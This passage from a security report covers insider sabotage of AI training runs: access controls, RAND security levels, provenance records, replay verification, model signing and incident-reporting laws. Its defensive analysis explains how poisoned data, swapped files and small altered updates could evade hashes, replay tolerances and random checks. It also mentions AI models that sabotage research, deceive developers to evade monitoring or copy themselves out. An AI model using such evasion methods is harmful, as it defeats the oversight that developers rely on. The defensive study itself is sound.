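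Two-person authorisation works best if no administrator has root rights by default. One administrator submits an exact command, a second approves it, and a service runs only that command. HPCwire (2023) describes a milder arrangement at MIT, where administrators can no longer log in as root and instead use sudo, a program that runs commands with root rights and records them. The record helps to establish who ran a command, but an administrator can still run one without a second person's approval. If the cluster needs 30 sensitive changes a day and each approval takes five minutes, approvals take two and a half hours of staff time a day. The operator can reduce this by requiring approval only for the most dangerous actions, such as cancelling other people's jobs, changing shared software, deleting backups or turning off logs, and can allow the same kind of emergency exception as in change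 review.

The last control protects logs from tampering. Each server sends its records within a second or so to a separate machine, which accepts new entries but does not allow changes to old ones. The people who run that machine should not also run the cluster. Someone who takes over a GPU server can then stop it from sending records, or make it send false ones, but cannot erase the record of how they got in. An alarm should go off if a server stops sending records.

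The logs would be a manageable size. If each server recorded 50 file changes a second at 200 bytes each, the cluster would produce about 86 gigabytes a day, or 16 terabytes in six months. Six months of logs would have covered the period from March to July 2024 when Tian's former colleagues say he interfered with their work. Recording changes only in shared directories would take far less space.

These controls don't stop researchers from sabotaging a run they are working on. Members of the video project need permission to change its code and data, so any of them could deliberately make harmful changes. Change review and logs can make sabotage riskier for the person attempting it, but permissions can't prevent it without also blocking legitimate work.

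### RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) examines how AI companies could prevent the theft of their most capable models. It draws on interviews with 32 people, including security staff at AI companies and government specialists, and lists 38 methods of attack. It also defines five security levels, each based on the strongest attacker it should be able to stop.

Security Level 1 (SL1) should stop amateurs. SL2 should stop professional hackers who make a moderate effort or are not targeting a particular company. SL3 should also stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and SL4 should stop most operations by leading state-backed groups. SL5 should withstand the most capable states when the theft is one of their top priorities. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND offers the lists of measures as a starting point for security teams, not as a formal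 standard.

RAND explicitly leaves insiders out of SL2 and first includes them at SL3, though it warns that they are one of the biggest risks to a company at SL2. It groups disgruntled employees with criminal hackers because defending against either takes a similar investment, and because a hacker who steals an employee's password looks much like an insider.

The main SL3 measure is to reduce the number of people who can access the weights. Anyone who still has access must use a restricted program that makes copying difficult, and sensitive actions can require approval from several people. The company also runs an insider threat programme, pays outside experts to test what a hostile employee could do, and regularly compares its systems with an approved copy. SL4 adds logs that hardware protects from alteration. It also adds a delay, which presumably gives someone time to review an action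 before it takes effect.

### Which measures also stop sabotage

RAND deliberately left out attacks on a model's integrity and availability, and its list of attacks omits poisoned training data. It reasoned that stolen weights give a thief the finished product, whereas much training data comes from public sources and is hard for one company to keep to itself. That reasoning makes sense for theft, but the risk of sabotage depends mainly on who can edit the copy of the data that the training run reads, even when the original text is public.

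Some of the measures help anyway.

| RAND measure | First level | Use against sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege; restrictions on shared accounts | SL1 | High, if they cover write access to code and data |
| Backup and recovery tools | SL1 | High against deletion; low against damage that nobody notices |
| Approval by several people | SL3 | High, if it covers changes as well as copying |
| Comparison with an approved copy of the system | SL3 | Reveals altered system software; may miss data and users' own code |
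| Restricted program for using the weights | SL3 | Protects a finished model; does little during training |
| Hardware limits on outgoing data | SL4 | None |
| Hardware-protected logs | SL4 | Help to identify who made a change |

Some of the most useful measures are among the cheapest. Many research jobs used OpenAI's package service through one login, which would have been questionable even under SL1, RAND's lowest security level.

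The limit on outgoing data makes it harder to steal a model but does not prevent data poisoning. At one megabyte per second, copying a one-terabyte model would take almost 12 days, which gives the company a good chance to notice. The 250 documents that planted a backdoor in the experiment by Souly and colleagues totaled about two megabytes, and the limit would not apply to them because they would be entering the cluster.

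The restricted program has a similar weakness. It suits a finished model, which people can use without direct access to its weights, but during training the researchers' own code has to change every weight at every step. A company could protect the saved checkpoints very well and still train with an optimiser that someone had altered. Encryption has the same limitation, since the training program needs the decrypted weights.

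A company could therefore meet RAND's SL3 benchmark for its weights while letting everyone in a department edit its datasets. SL3 would still accurately describe the company's protection against theft.

### Work on the highest level

When RAND published its report, nobody knew how to reach SL5 with a model in ordinary use. SecurityWeek quoted the report's conclusion that protecting internet-connected models against the most capable attackers was "currently not feasible".

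The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, started work on the problem in March 2025. It aims to make Security Level 5 (SL5) achievable by 2028 or 2029, and about 100 people take part in the technical work, including security engineers from leading AI companies (SL5 Task Force's *About The Security Level 5 Task Force*). The plan covers cyber, physical, insider and supply-chain security (Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*).

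The group's first standard appeared in May 2026 (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*). It is still incomplete, and an online edition, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, lists as future work a comparison with the controls that the US Defense Department requires for secret data. The standard's threat model includes attackers with budgets of up to $1 billion, far more than an intern could raise.

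The most important change from RAND's report, for sabotage, is the broader scope. The chapter *Threat Model* covers integrity and availability as well as secrecy, and it includes a model's inputs among the assets to protect because an attacker could use them to poison the model or plant a backdoor. It also treats AI models that might sabotage research as a distinct form of insider threat. Two months later, agents at OpenAI replaced a container that other jobs might have loaded, which suggests that this precaution was sensible.

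One proposed protection is for AI chips to run only authorised code, which would make it much harder to slip an altered PyTorch package into a training run. According to the chapter *Security Architecture*, current chips fall short of this. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on a separate processor to check code and isolate memory, so an attacker who controlled that processor might defeat both.

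According to the chapter, someone could also combine several permitted operations to steal data. Sabotage is a related problem, because a chip can check that a program has the right signature but not whether the signer understood what the program would do. If a researcher gets a harmful optimiser approved, the chip will run it, so safety depends on how well code is reviewed before it is authorised.

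RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends its earlier framework to cover research methods. It lists 44 ways outsiders could learn a company's methods and proposes five levels of protection. Such knowledge is harder to contain than weights because it is spread across code, documents and people's memories. The new levels also address disclosure, so they do not close the 2024 report's gap on sabotage.

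### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind say they do

Anthropic began applying a stricter security standard, ASL-3, when it released its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025. ASL-3 is part of Anthropic's own safety policy and is not the same as RAND's SL3. The company described more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to model weights, limits on outgoing data, stricter change management, and a rule allowing only approved software on staff computers.

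Shortly before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the standard by amending its policy to exclude "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who had, or could request, access to systems that process model weights. Anthropic still aimed to protect the weights from other employees, and some of its controls would also hinder the excluded insiders. But the exclusion covered the people best placed to tamper with a training run, because training a model requires processing its weights.

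On this point ASL-3 was less demanding than RAND's SL3, which includes disgruntled employees with no exception for those who have access. The exclusion may have been realistic. Protecting weights from people who work with them every day is expensive, and Anthropic might have preferred to state the limit rather than promise protection it could not deliver. The 2025 standard is therefore not a claim that Anthropic could stop a trusted engineer from stealing the weights.

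Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommended a security level for each dangerous ability a model might acquire. It recommended SL2 for models that could give substantial help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, SL3 for a model that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for one that could automate it.

Google presented these as minimum levels for the whole industry, so they are not evidence of what its own clusters had achieved, and it may well protect its models better than the minimum. RAND's definition of SL2 does not cover insiders, so a company could follow the recommendation for a model with dangerous cyber abilities and have no particular defence against its own staff.

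Both documents date from 2025 and were mainly about theft, and companies revise such policies often. Anthropic's stricter change management could help against sabotage, but only if it applies to training code and data, which was unclear from the company's public description. It is also unclear from xAI's and OpenAI's published plans whether a second person must approve changes to training code and data.

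Practice can also lag behind a stated standard. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that AI developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops, though she expected this to become less common. Even RAND's SL2 benchmark, which does not cover insider threats, requires companies to store weights only on servers, so a developer with a copy on a laptop would not meet it.

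## AIBoMGen and replay: proving what a training run did

An audit log can show who changed a file, but a team may also need to prove which data, settings and software produced a model. A provenance record lists them and has a digital signature that outsiders can check. Replay reruns part of the training to check whether the result matches.

*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype from Ghent University in Belgium that produces such a record for every model it trains. AIBOM stands for "AI bill of materials", a list of what went into a model.

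### From submission to signed record

A user submits a model, a dataset and settings, such as the number of passes through the data. Users cannot submit their own code, because the platform runs only training programs approved by its operators. A scheduler sends the job to a worker machine, which downloads the files and trains the model in an isolated container. The container's software is read-only and runs without administrator rights, which makes it hard for a job to alter the training program.

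When training ends, the worker hashes the inputs and outputs, including the dataset, the finished model and the performance figures. It lists the hashes in a file in the in-toto format, an open standard for recording how software was made. It then writes the bill of materials, which also describes the container and the settings. The platform signs both files with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signatures were made with that private key and that the files have not changed since.

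Someone who receives the model can hash their copy and compare the result with the record. The platform can also rehash everything in its own storage and report any file that no longer matches.

Vandendriessche and colleagues tested AIBoMGen on one computer with a consumer graphics card, training small TensorFlow models on tabular and image data. Producing the record took 0.35 to 0.39 seconds, whether training lasted 13 seconds or 231. That added about 3% to the shortest job and less than 0.2% to the longest.

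Hashing would take longer for runs on a large cluster because their files are larger. At one gigabyte per second, a single server would need 17.5 hours to hash Apertus's 63 terabytes of text. A hundred servers sharing the work could finish in about 11 minutes, a small delay for a run that lasts weeks.

The evaluation considers four kinds of attack. It argues from the system's design and doesn't report how many attacks the researchers tried or stopped.

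| Target | Main defences | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Safe loading of models; checks on the data's format | Poisoned data in a valid format |
| Training process | Read-only container; a compulsory record for every job | An escape from the container; a flaw in the platform's code |
| Finished files | Hashes, signatures and restricted storage | False records signed with a stolen key |
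| Access | Logins through Microsoft's Azure service | A stolen login, since the platform has no alarm for suspicious activity |

### When a file changes after someone hashes it

Suppose a team approves a file of image captions on Monday and notes its hash, which begins 7c1e. On Tuesday a job downloads the file and trains on it, and the signed record lists the same hash. On Wednesday someone edits one caption in the stored copy, so its hash now begins b904. The next storage check finds that this hash doesn't match the record. The edit came too late to affect the model, but the mismatch shows that the team should not reuse the file.

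If the edit happens on Monday night, the job trains on the altered file and the record lists that file's hash, b904. The stored copy matches the record, so all of AIBoMGen's checks pass. The team can detect the change only by comparing the record with the hash taken on Monday before the edit, so it has to protect that hash as well as the file.

Edits to the data during training can be harder to detect. AIBoMGen's worker downloads the data first, so a later edit to the stored copy should not affect the run. But large jobs usually read their data from shared storage during training. An insider could replace a file for a few hours and restore the original before the worker hashes it. The record would then list the approved hash even though the model had trained on different data. Making the data read-only for the whole run would close this gap.

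### A valid signature on a harmful run

A signed record shows which code ran, but not whether that code was benign. Suppose a cluster accepts users' code, and an authorised engineer submits an optimiser that occasionally reverses an update. The platform hashes the file, runs it and signs a record that lists it correctly. Every check passes because nobody changed the file after the engineer submitted it.

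AIBoMGen avoids this case by not running users' code, but it has the same weakness with data. Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge that a poisoned dataset would evade detection if its format was valid. A user could upload text containing the 250 documents from Souly and colleagues' experiment and receive a properly signed record of the backdoored model.

The record would still help investigators afterwards, for example by showing which LlamaGen runs had loaded the same copy of T5. If the original code were also preserved, the two sides at ByteDance would have less to dispute.

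Refusing users' code would seriously hinder a research team that often edits PyTorch to find faults. The AIBoMGen paper presents the system as a proof of concept and acknowledges that stronger guarantees leave developers less freedom.

Everyone who relies on the records must also trust the platform's administrators. The prototype signs everything with one key, and an administrator who could use it could sign a record of a run that never took place. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest keeping the key in a hardware security module, a device that signs files without revealing the key. That would stop an administrator from copying the key, but not necessarily from using the device to sign a false record.

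Some other systems use processors that isolate a program even from the machine's administrators and sign a statement of what ran. This reduces the need to trust the administrators but requires trust in the chip's manufacturer. Researchers have also repeatedly found flaws in such processors.

### Running part of the training again

Replay, which engineers use to track down faults, can also test a record without relying on the machine that produced it. An engineer repeats the recorded steps from one checkpoint with clean software and compares the resulting weights with the next checkpoint. If the two sets of weights differ by more than rounding could explain, the original run did something missing from the record.

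The replay needs the original random seeds, because different seeds would produce different weights even if nobody had tampered with the run. Some replay systems also save the list of examples in each batch. An engineer should check that the declared seed produces this list. Otherwise, replaying the saved list would reproduce the clock-based shuffling alleged at ByteDance without revealing it.

Even with the same seed, GPU arithmetic may not repeat exactly. *Verde* (2025) explains that the order of additions matters because a computer rounds after each one. If it keeps four digits, adding 0.4 and 0.4 and then 1,000 gives 1,001, because 1,000.8 rounds up. Starting with 1,000 and adding each 0.4 separately gives 1,000, because 1,000.4 rounds down each time. A GPU divides a sum among thousands of parallel threads, which may not combine their results in the same order each time.

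Engineers can set one type of GPU to perform operations in a fixed order, but *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) points out that those settings do not make results match across different types. Verde's software fixes the order across different hardware. *Hawkeye* (2026) instead reproduces Nvidia GPUs' matrix multiplications on a CPU, and its results matched bit for bit in every test. A CPU would be far too slow to repeat much of a large run, but it could settle a dispute about a few calculations.

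### What a tolerance can hide

If exact repetition is impossible, the person checking the run has to decide how much difference to allow. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, measure the difference relative to how far the weights moved:

error = distance between replayed and saved weights ÷ distance the weights moved in the replay

The tolerance is ten times the largest error found when replaying parts of a run known to be honest. For a small image classifier, this produced tolerances between 0.05 and 0.84, depending on the run. At 0.84, the saved weights could be wrong by 84% of the distance they should have moved and still pass.

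One faked run passed for this reason. Its forger had stopped training after 35 genuine steps of a 50-step segment, and the error was 0.58, within that test's tolerance of 0.65.

A tolerance could also hide a brief version of the oversized updates alleged at ByteDance. Suppose each of 50 steps moves the weights by the same distance, and someone doubles one step. If all the steps point the same way, the error is 1/50 of the total movement, or 2%. If their directions are unrelated, the error is about 14%, because the total movement is only √50 steps. A tolerance of 0.05 would miss the first case and one of 0.84 would miss both, while an exact comparison would catch either.

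### From proof-of-learning to random checks

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed replay as a way for someone to prove that they had trained a model, for example in a dispute over a stolen one. The trainer saves checkpoints and records the order of the data, and a verifier repeats selected steps. The paper argued that forging these records would take at least as much work as training the model.

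Later that year, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) showed that a forger could construct a training history that passed the check with less work than honest training. The published procedure checked the largest updates in each pass through the data, so an insider who knows this rule can hide sabotage in smaller updates.

Newer systems choose segments at random after the trainer has committed to the checkpoints by publishing their hashes. If a share s of the segments is false and the verifier checks k of them, the chance of finding at least one is about

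1 − (1 − s)^k

If 10% of the segments are false, checking 10 gives a 65% chance of catching at least one, and checking 29 gives a 95% chance. Nguyen and colleagues' tests roughly matched this formula. SciCheck also rejected every run in which they had randomly reversed parts of the gradient, but they had tampered with every step, so checking any segment would have exposed it.

Rare tampering is harder to find. Goku's former team members describe updates that only occasionally went the wrong way. If that happened at random in one step out of 1,000, replaying ten segments of 50 steps would have only a 39% chance of including a tampered step. Detection would be even less likely if an insider needed to tamper with just one segment to plant a backdoor. Nguyen and colleagues put that chance at 1.5% to 12% for their runs.

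SciCheck also examines gradient statistics, which is easier than replaying the training but depends on honest reports. A forger can pass by submitting statistics copied from a genuine run. This would be a serious limitation at ByteDance, where the colleagues allege that some of the code falsified the monitoring figures.

The checkpoints also have to belong to the model being examined. Each segment should start with exactly the weights that ended the previous one, and the final weights should match the finished model. SciCheck does not yet enforce this, so someone could submit checkpoints from an honest run alongside a different model.

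*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compares gradients instead of weights to try to limit cheating within the tolerance. It checks the whole range of differences, because an average can hide a large change to a few weights. None of the attacks tested on language, image and image-generation models succeeded, including one designed to stay within the tolerance. That attack defeated proof-of-learning in at least one setting.

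OVIG added 14.3% computing overhead and wrongly rejected at most 1.1% of honest segments. Su and colleagues designed it for companies that pay an outside provider to train a model, and they exclude attacks on the optimiser's saved state. An insider who could edit a checkpoint might be able to carry out such an attack.

### What replaying 1% of a run would cost

A 30-day job on 10,000 GPUs uses 7.2 million GPU-hours. Replaying 1% of it takes 72,000 GPU-hours, which costs $144,000 at $2 per GPU-hour and would occupy the full cluster for 7.2 hours. A smaller group of GPUs might not have enough memory, and dividing the work differently could change the rounding.

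If the team saves a checkpoint every hour, 1% of the run is about seven segments. Checking that many would give the team a 52% chance of exposing tampering that affected a tenth of all segments, but only a 1% chance of catching an insider who altered a single hour. Checking 29 segments would raise the 52% to 95%, at a cost of $580,000.

Replaying shorter segments would cost less. Twenty-nine five-minute segments would cost about $48,000 to replay, but saving a checkpoint every five minutes would slow training. The team could instead save occasional pairs of checkpoints five minutes apart, provided that an insider couldn't predict when it would do so.

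A random 1% check is therefore affordable for a large developer and reasonably good at finding persistent tampering, but it is unlikely to catch a single careful change. When a team already suspects a particular week or machine, it can spend the same money replaying that part of the run.

### Replay inside ByteDance

ByteDance now uses replay to find faulty GPUs. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang et al., 2026) describes a system that fixes the seeds, the GPU calculations and the order of communication so that training repeats bit for bit. This changed the time per step by no more than 0.01%, which suggests that exact replay need not slow a large run. When something looks wrong, the system gives two copies of the model the same data and compares hashes of their intermediate results. This comparison adds 3% to the running time. The system has handled 40 incidents.

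It could also have helped detect some of the sabotage alleged in 2024, because an altered copy of PyTorch on one machine might make the two copies of the model disagree. It could miss an alteration present on every machine, as could a comparison of installed files across the cluster. The method also works only if the fault recurs during the test, whereas comparing a clean replay with an old checkpoint can reveal a fault that happened only once.

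A second ByteDance system avoids replaying whole steps. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, consider full reruns too expensive for large jobs. Their system looks for suspicious calculations and checks them when the GPUs would otherwise be idle, which reduces performance by 0.86%. It found 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours. Repeating a calculation with the same software can expose a faulty chip, but altered software would probably give the same wrong answer twice. Detecting sabotage therefore requires a replay with a clean copy of the program, from a source the suspected insider could not change.

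### Signing standards and who uses them

Companies have made more progress on signing finished models than on recording how they trained them. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing software in April 2025. The software works with models of any format or size, according to *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025). Developers can sign with Sigstore, a service that links a signature to the signer's login and enters it in a public log, so they don't have to protect a signing key for years.

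Nvidia has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF also reports adding signatures to Kaggle, Google's site for sharing data and models, but describes automatic signing there as a prototype. These reports are evidence that signing is used to a limited extent for models ready for release. They don't show that any developer signs the checkpoints and datasets on its training cluster, where an insider could sabotage a model before anyone signs it.

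A second standard, SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), covers how software was made. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) lists what SLSA records contain, including the system that built the software, the instructions and settings, and hashes of the components. For a model, the components would include the training data and any base model. Google (2023) proposed using SLSA for AI models because a signature alone leaves many questions about a model unanswered. AIBoMGen's records follow the same idea and use the same in-toto format.

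Signatures also protect only the files they cover. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) warns that developers often sign a model's weights but leave out the templates and settings that affect its behaviour. The changes to Grok's system prompt in 2025 would not have invalidated a signature on its weights. Signing the whole release would close this gap, but according to the paper, this is rare on sites that distribute open models.

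Converting a model after training creates another gap, because many people run a compressed copy, often made by someone other than the model's developer. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most popular collections of compressed models and found that none recorded enough for an outsider to reproduce the files exactly. The usual file format has no place to record the software environment.

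Files often fail to reproduce only because information is missing. For four of the collections, Liu and Tsai supplied two settings that the publishers had left out and reproduced seven of eight files bit for bit. A training team could record those settings whenever it converts a model, so that a colleague could repeat the conversion and compare hashes before release. Without that check, an insider could alter the weights during conversion, and the company would sign the altered file as its own.

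## Laws and reporting rules on unauthorised changes to models

A California law, a New York law and a European code of practice, all adopted since July 2025, deal with tampering by a developer's own staff. Under these rules, large developers are expected to describe how they protect their models and to report certain incidents to the authorities. If the interference alleged at ByteDance had happened at a company the rules cover, the European code might have required a report, but the two American laws almost certainly would not have.

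Laws that are not specific to AI also apply. US courts convicted Ramesh and Lu under a computer-crime statute, and the Chinese court found that Tian had broken his contract.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Voluntary; published in July 2025 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | The same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Companies that sign it and have models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
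| What they publish | A safety framework, including protection of weights | A similar framework | Summaries where needed; the full reports go to the EU's AI Office |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None in the code; fines under the AI Act |

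### California: a promise the developer writes itself

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (Cal OES, 2025). The law requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that addresses ten subjects (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). One is how the developer protects unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This wording covers employees as well as outsiders, and it includes sabotage, which RAND's security levels left out.

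The law does not set a minimum level of protection, and it gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague. A developer that promises two-person approval for every change to its weights, and then ignores the promise, risks a penalty of up to $1 million, but it would be much harder to show that a developer had broken a promise of "appropriate safeguards". The penalty is also small for the companies the law covers, at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for each violation.

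The clause refers to weights but not to training code, datasets or shared software. Altering an optimiser changes the weights that a run produces, so the state could argue that the clause covers this too. The clause would not cover the copy of T5 that LlamaGen used, because T5's weights were already public.

### Would the ByteDance incident have counted?

A covered developer has to report any of four kinds of "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it.

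| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | The ByteDance allegations |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, modification of or theft of a frontier model's weights, resulting in death or bodily injury | Arguably a modification of weights, but nobody was hurt |
| Harm from a "catastrophic risk": more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, through certain acts by a model | A claimed loss of $1.1 million, allegedly caused by a person |
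| Loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury | None alleged |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | The colleagues say a person's code falsified the monitoring figures |

Nothing in the right-hand column meets the definition in the same row. Even the rumoured $10 million loss would be 1% of the $1 billion property threshold.

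Goku was probably also too small for the law to apply. If a GPU performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, reaching 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million GPU-hours. A job on 100 machines with eight GPUs each would need almost ten years. Interns are most likely to have broad access on research projects of this size, and the law doesn't cover these projects, even at a company whose main models it does cover.

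Under the first definition, whether tampering is reportable depends on its result. If an insider plants a backdoor in a model and the company finds it before release, nobody has been hurt, and the company can correct the data, retrain the model and tell no one outside. If the company finds the backdoor a year later, after the model has caused an injury, it has 15 days to report. The state would therefore learn little from attempts that companies caught in time.

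Unlike the others, the fourth definition does not require an injury. A model that secretly disabled its developer's monitoring could trigger a report if this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, but an employee who did the same would not.

SB 53's whistleblower protections could still bring an insider problem to light. They cover employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, which the law defines more broadly for this purpose to include weight tampering that damages property. If such an employee reasonably believes that the company is not following its published framework, they can tell the state's attorney general, and the company may not punish them for it. For example, a security engineer could report that dozens of people had write access that the framework said they did not have.

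### New York: the same definition and a shorter deadline

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that the law can apply to companies headquartered anywhere, so a Chinese developer could be covered if its model operates in the state. Academic research at accredited New York colleges is exempt.

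New York opened a registration portal on 10 November 2026, and large developers must register by 1 January. Their published frameworks must cover the protection of unreleased weights, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state may also act against companies that fail to register, though a spokesperson would not explain how. On 17 November the attorney general announced a new unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Private individuals cannot sue under the Act, so a researcher whose training run a colleague sabotaged could not use it to claim damages.

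The New York State Senate's text defines an incident using the same words as California's law for unauthorised access to weights and changes to them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes the two laws as substantially identical. New York's law should therefore give the same result for ByteDance as California's, with no report due.

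When an incident does count, the developer must report it within 72 hours of deciding that it occurred, or of learning facts that make this reasonable to believe. The developer may not know much by then. The two sides in the ByteDance case still disagree about what happened, so a report sent within 72 hours of the discovery would have contained mostly suspicions. The company would have needed to word it carefully because it would have concerned a named or easily identified employee.

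The New York legislature has also considered minimum standards for the frameworks, in a State Senate bill dated 15 May, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

### The European code: insiders by name

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. One way to comply is to follow the code of practice, whose security chapter covers insiders in more detail than either American law. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text, which defines insider threats as "hostile operations by humans, AI models, and/or AI systems" with access to sensitive resources. The definition also includes accidental leaks, and the examples range from disgruntled employees to senior management.

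Companies that sign must take four measures against insiders, or find others that achieve the same aims:

- background checks on anyone who has, or might reasonably obtain, read or write access to unreleased weights;
- training staff to recognise and report insider threats;
- isolating models so that they cannot copy themselves out;
- "checking training data for indications of tampering".

The last measure is the most relevant to sabotage. It would apply to the saved caption features that, in one version of the allegations, Tian filled with noise. It would also apply to the poisoned documents in the experiment by Souly and colleagues, though those would be hard to find. The list has no equivalent check for training code, so it might not reveal a reversed optimiser or an altered copy of PyTorch. Elsewhere the chapter restricts account sharing and requires periodic tests of employees' integrity.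 The restriction would have applied to the single login that many research jobs at OpenAI used.

The security commitments do not apply to a model that is less capable than one anybody can download, so many research projects on a shared cluster would be exempt. This exemption makes sense for theft, because a thief gains little from an inferior model, but it makes less sense for sabotage, because a team can still lose months of work on such a model.

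The code itself carries no penalties, and a company that doesn't sign it can show in other ways that it complies with the AI Act. Article 101 of the Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

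It is less clear whether the code would have required a report about ByteDance. Signatories must report an incident if their model's involvement led, directly or indirectly, to one of several kinds of harm. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 to report serious harm to property. A narrow reading excludes the ByteDance case, because the models there were damaged but did not cause the damage. However, the code counts the theft of weights as a breach, even though the model does nothing to cause the theft. On that broader reading, an insider who used administrator rights without permission to corrupt a model might also have caused a reportable breach.

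The answer also depends on which account of events at ByteDance is true. Tian admits to roughly five manual stoppages in ten days, which would hardly be a serious breach. His former colleagues allege that he made hidden changes to shared software for five months, which could well be one. Wasted computing time is probably not "harm to property", though corrupted files might be.

The code's staged reports allow for early uncertainty better than a single deadline would. The company can leave gaps in the first report, updates it at least every four weeks, and submits a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. According to the code's preamble, evidence may be lost or overwritten before a company knows about an incident, so companies should set up record-keeping in advance.

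### What a developer could tell a regulator about insiders

Both American laws require large developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their own models, normally every three months. The laws largely let developers decide what the summaries contain. Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, proposed a common format that would also suit the EU code, in which developers would present evidence on insiders under three headings.

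"Means" covers what an insider could do with the company's internal models. The developer would test whether these models give more help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks than public models do, and whether they refuse clearly harmful instructions from authorised staff. "Motive" covers background checks, breaches of security rules, and how many people the company has flagged as a concern. "Opportunity" covers how many people can use each internal model, fine-tune it or access its weights, and how many can use versions without the usual safety filters. It also covers logging, approval by several people for sensitive actions, past breaches, and the results of tests in which experts act as hostile employees.

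After a significant, unforeseen security incident, the developer would have to make a new argument that the model is still safe to use internally. If the incident had seriously undermined the old argument, the developer would have 14 days to send a full update. This requirement would cover some tampering that the laws miss, because it applies even without an injury.

The proposal still does not fully cover a case like ByteDance's. Delaney and colleagues mention the danger of a rogue employee corrupting training code, but they exclude harm that insiders cause without using their access to internal models. Tian is accused of editing shared files, which would not have required access to a model. The list covers who can access the weights but does not specifically cover who can change the datasets, Python packages and launch scripts used to produce them. A regulator interested in sabotage could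 easily add this.

Delaney and colleagues also report that leading developers do not claim to withstand sophisticated insiders, such as those who work with foreign intelligence services. They quote Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which excluded such insiders from the company's ASL-3 standard because defending against them requires investment "beyond what we've currently achieved". If Anthropic still used its broader 2025 definition, which was based on access to the systems that process weights, the exclusion also covers many ordinary engineers.

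### How much to publish

Delaney and colleagues want most of the evidence on insiders to go to regulators in a confidential annex. They argue that details of vetting, monitoring and access rules could guide a hostile employee, and that companies rarely publish security test results for the same reason. For example, an engineer who learned that the company monitored downloads but not edits to datasets would know that tampering with a dataset was less likely to be detected than downloading it.

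The argument for publishing controls is that outsiders need to see them to judge them. Even members of Congress had to ask xAI which of its promised checks on prompt changes it had introduced. Publication also creates a standard to hold the company to. Under SB 53, a large developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about how it follows its framework, but that rule has little effect if the framework contains no specific claims.

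Secrecy probably protects less against insiders than against outsiders. A cluster administrator already knows which logs exist and who reads them, and would learn little from a published summary, though an intern or a spy applying for a job would learn more. The details most worth hiding are those that most employees don't know, such as what triggers an alert or whom the company is watching.

Much of what outsiders need is less sensitive. A developer could state whether a second person must approve changes to training code and data, how many people can make such changes on their own, and whether an independent tester has tried to get around the rule. Reading that every change needs approval would mostly discourage an insider. Disclosing that 300 people can edit the data on their own would be embarrassing and might help an attacker slightly, but it would also put pressure on the company to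 reduce the number.

Rules in California and the EU limit how much of this information the public sees. California lets developers remove details from published documents to protect their security, but they must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, and from January 2027 the state's emergency office will publish an anonymised annual summary of them. Under the EU code, the AI Office receives unredacted reports unless national security law requires redactions, and the public sees a shorter version.

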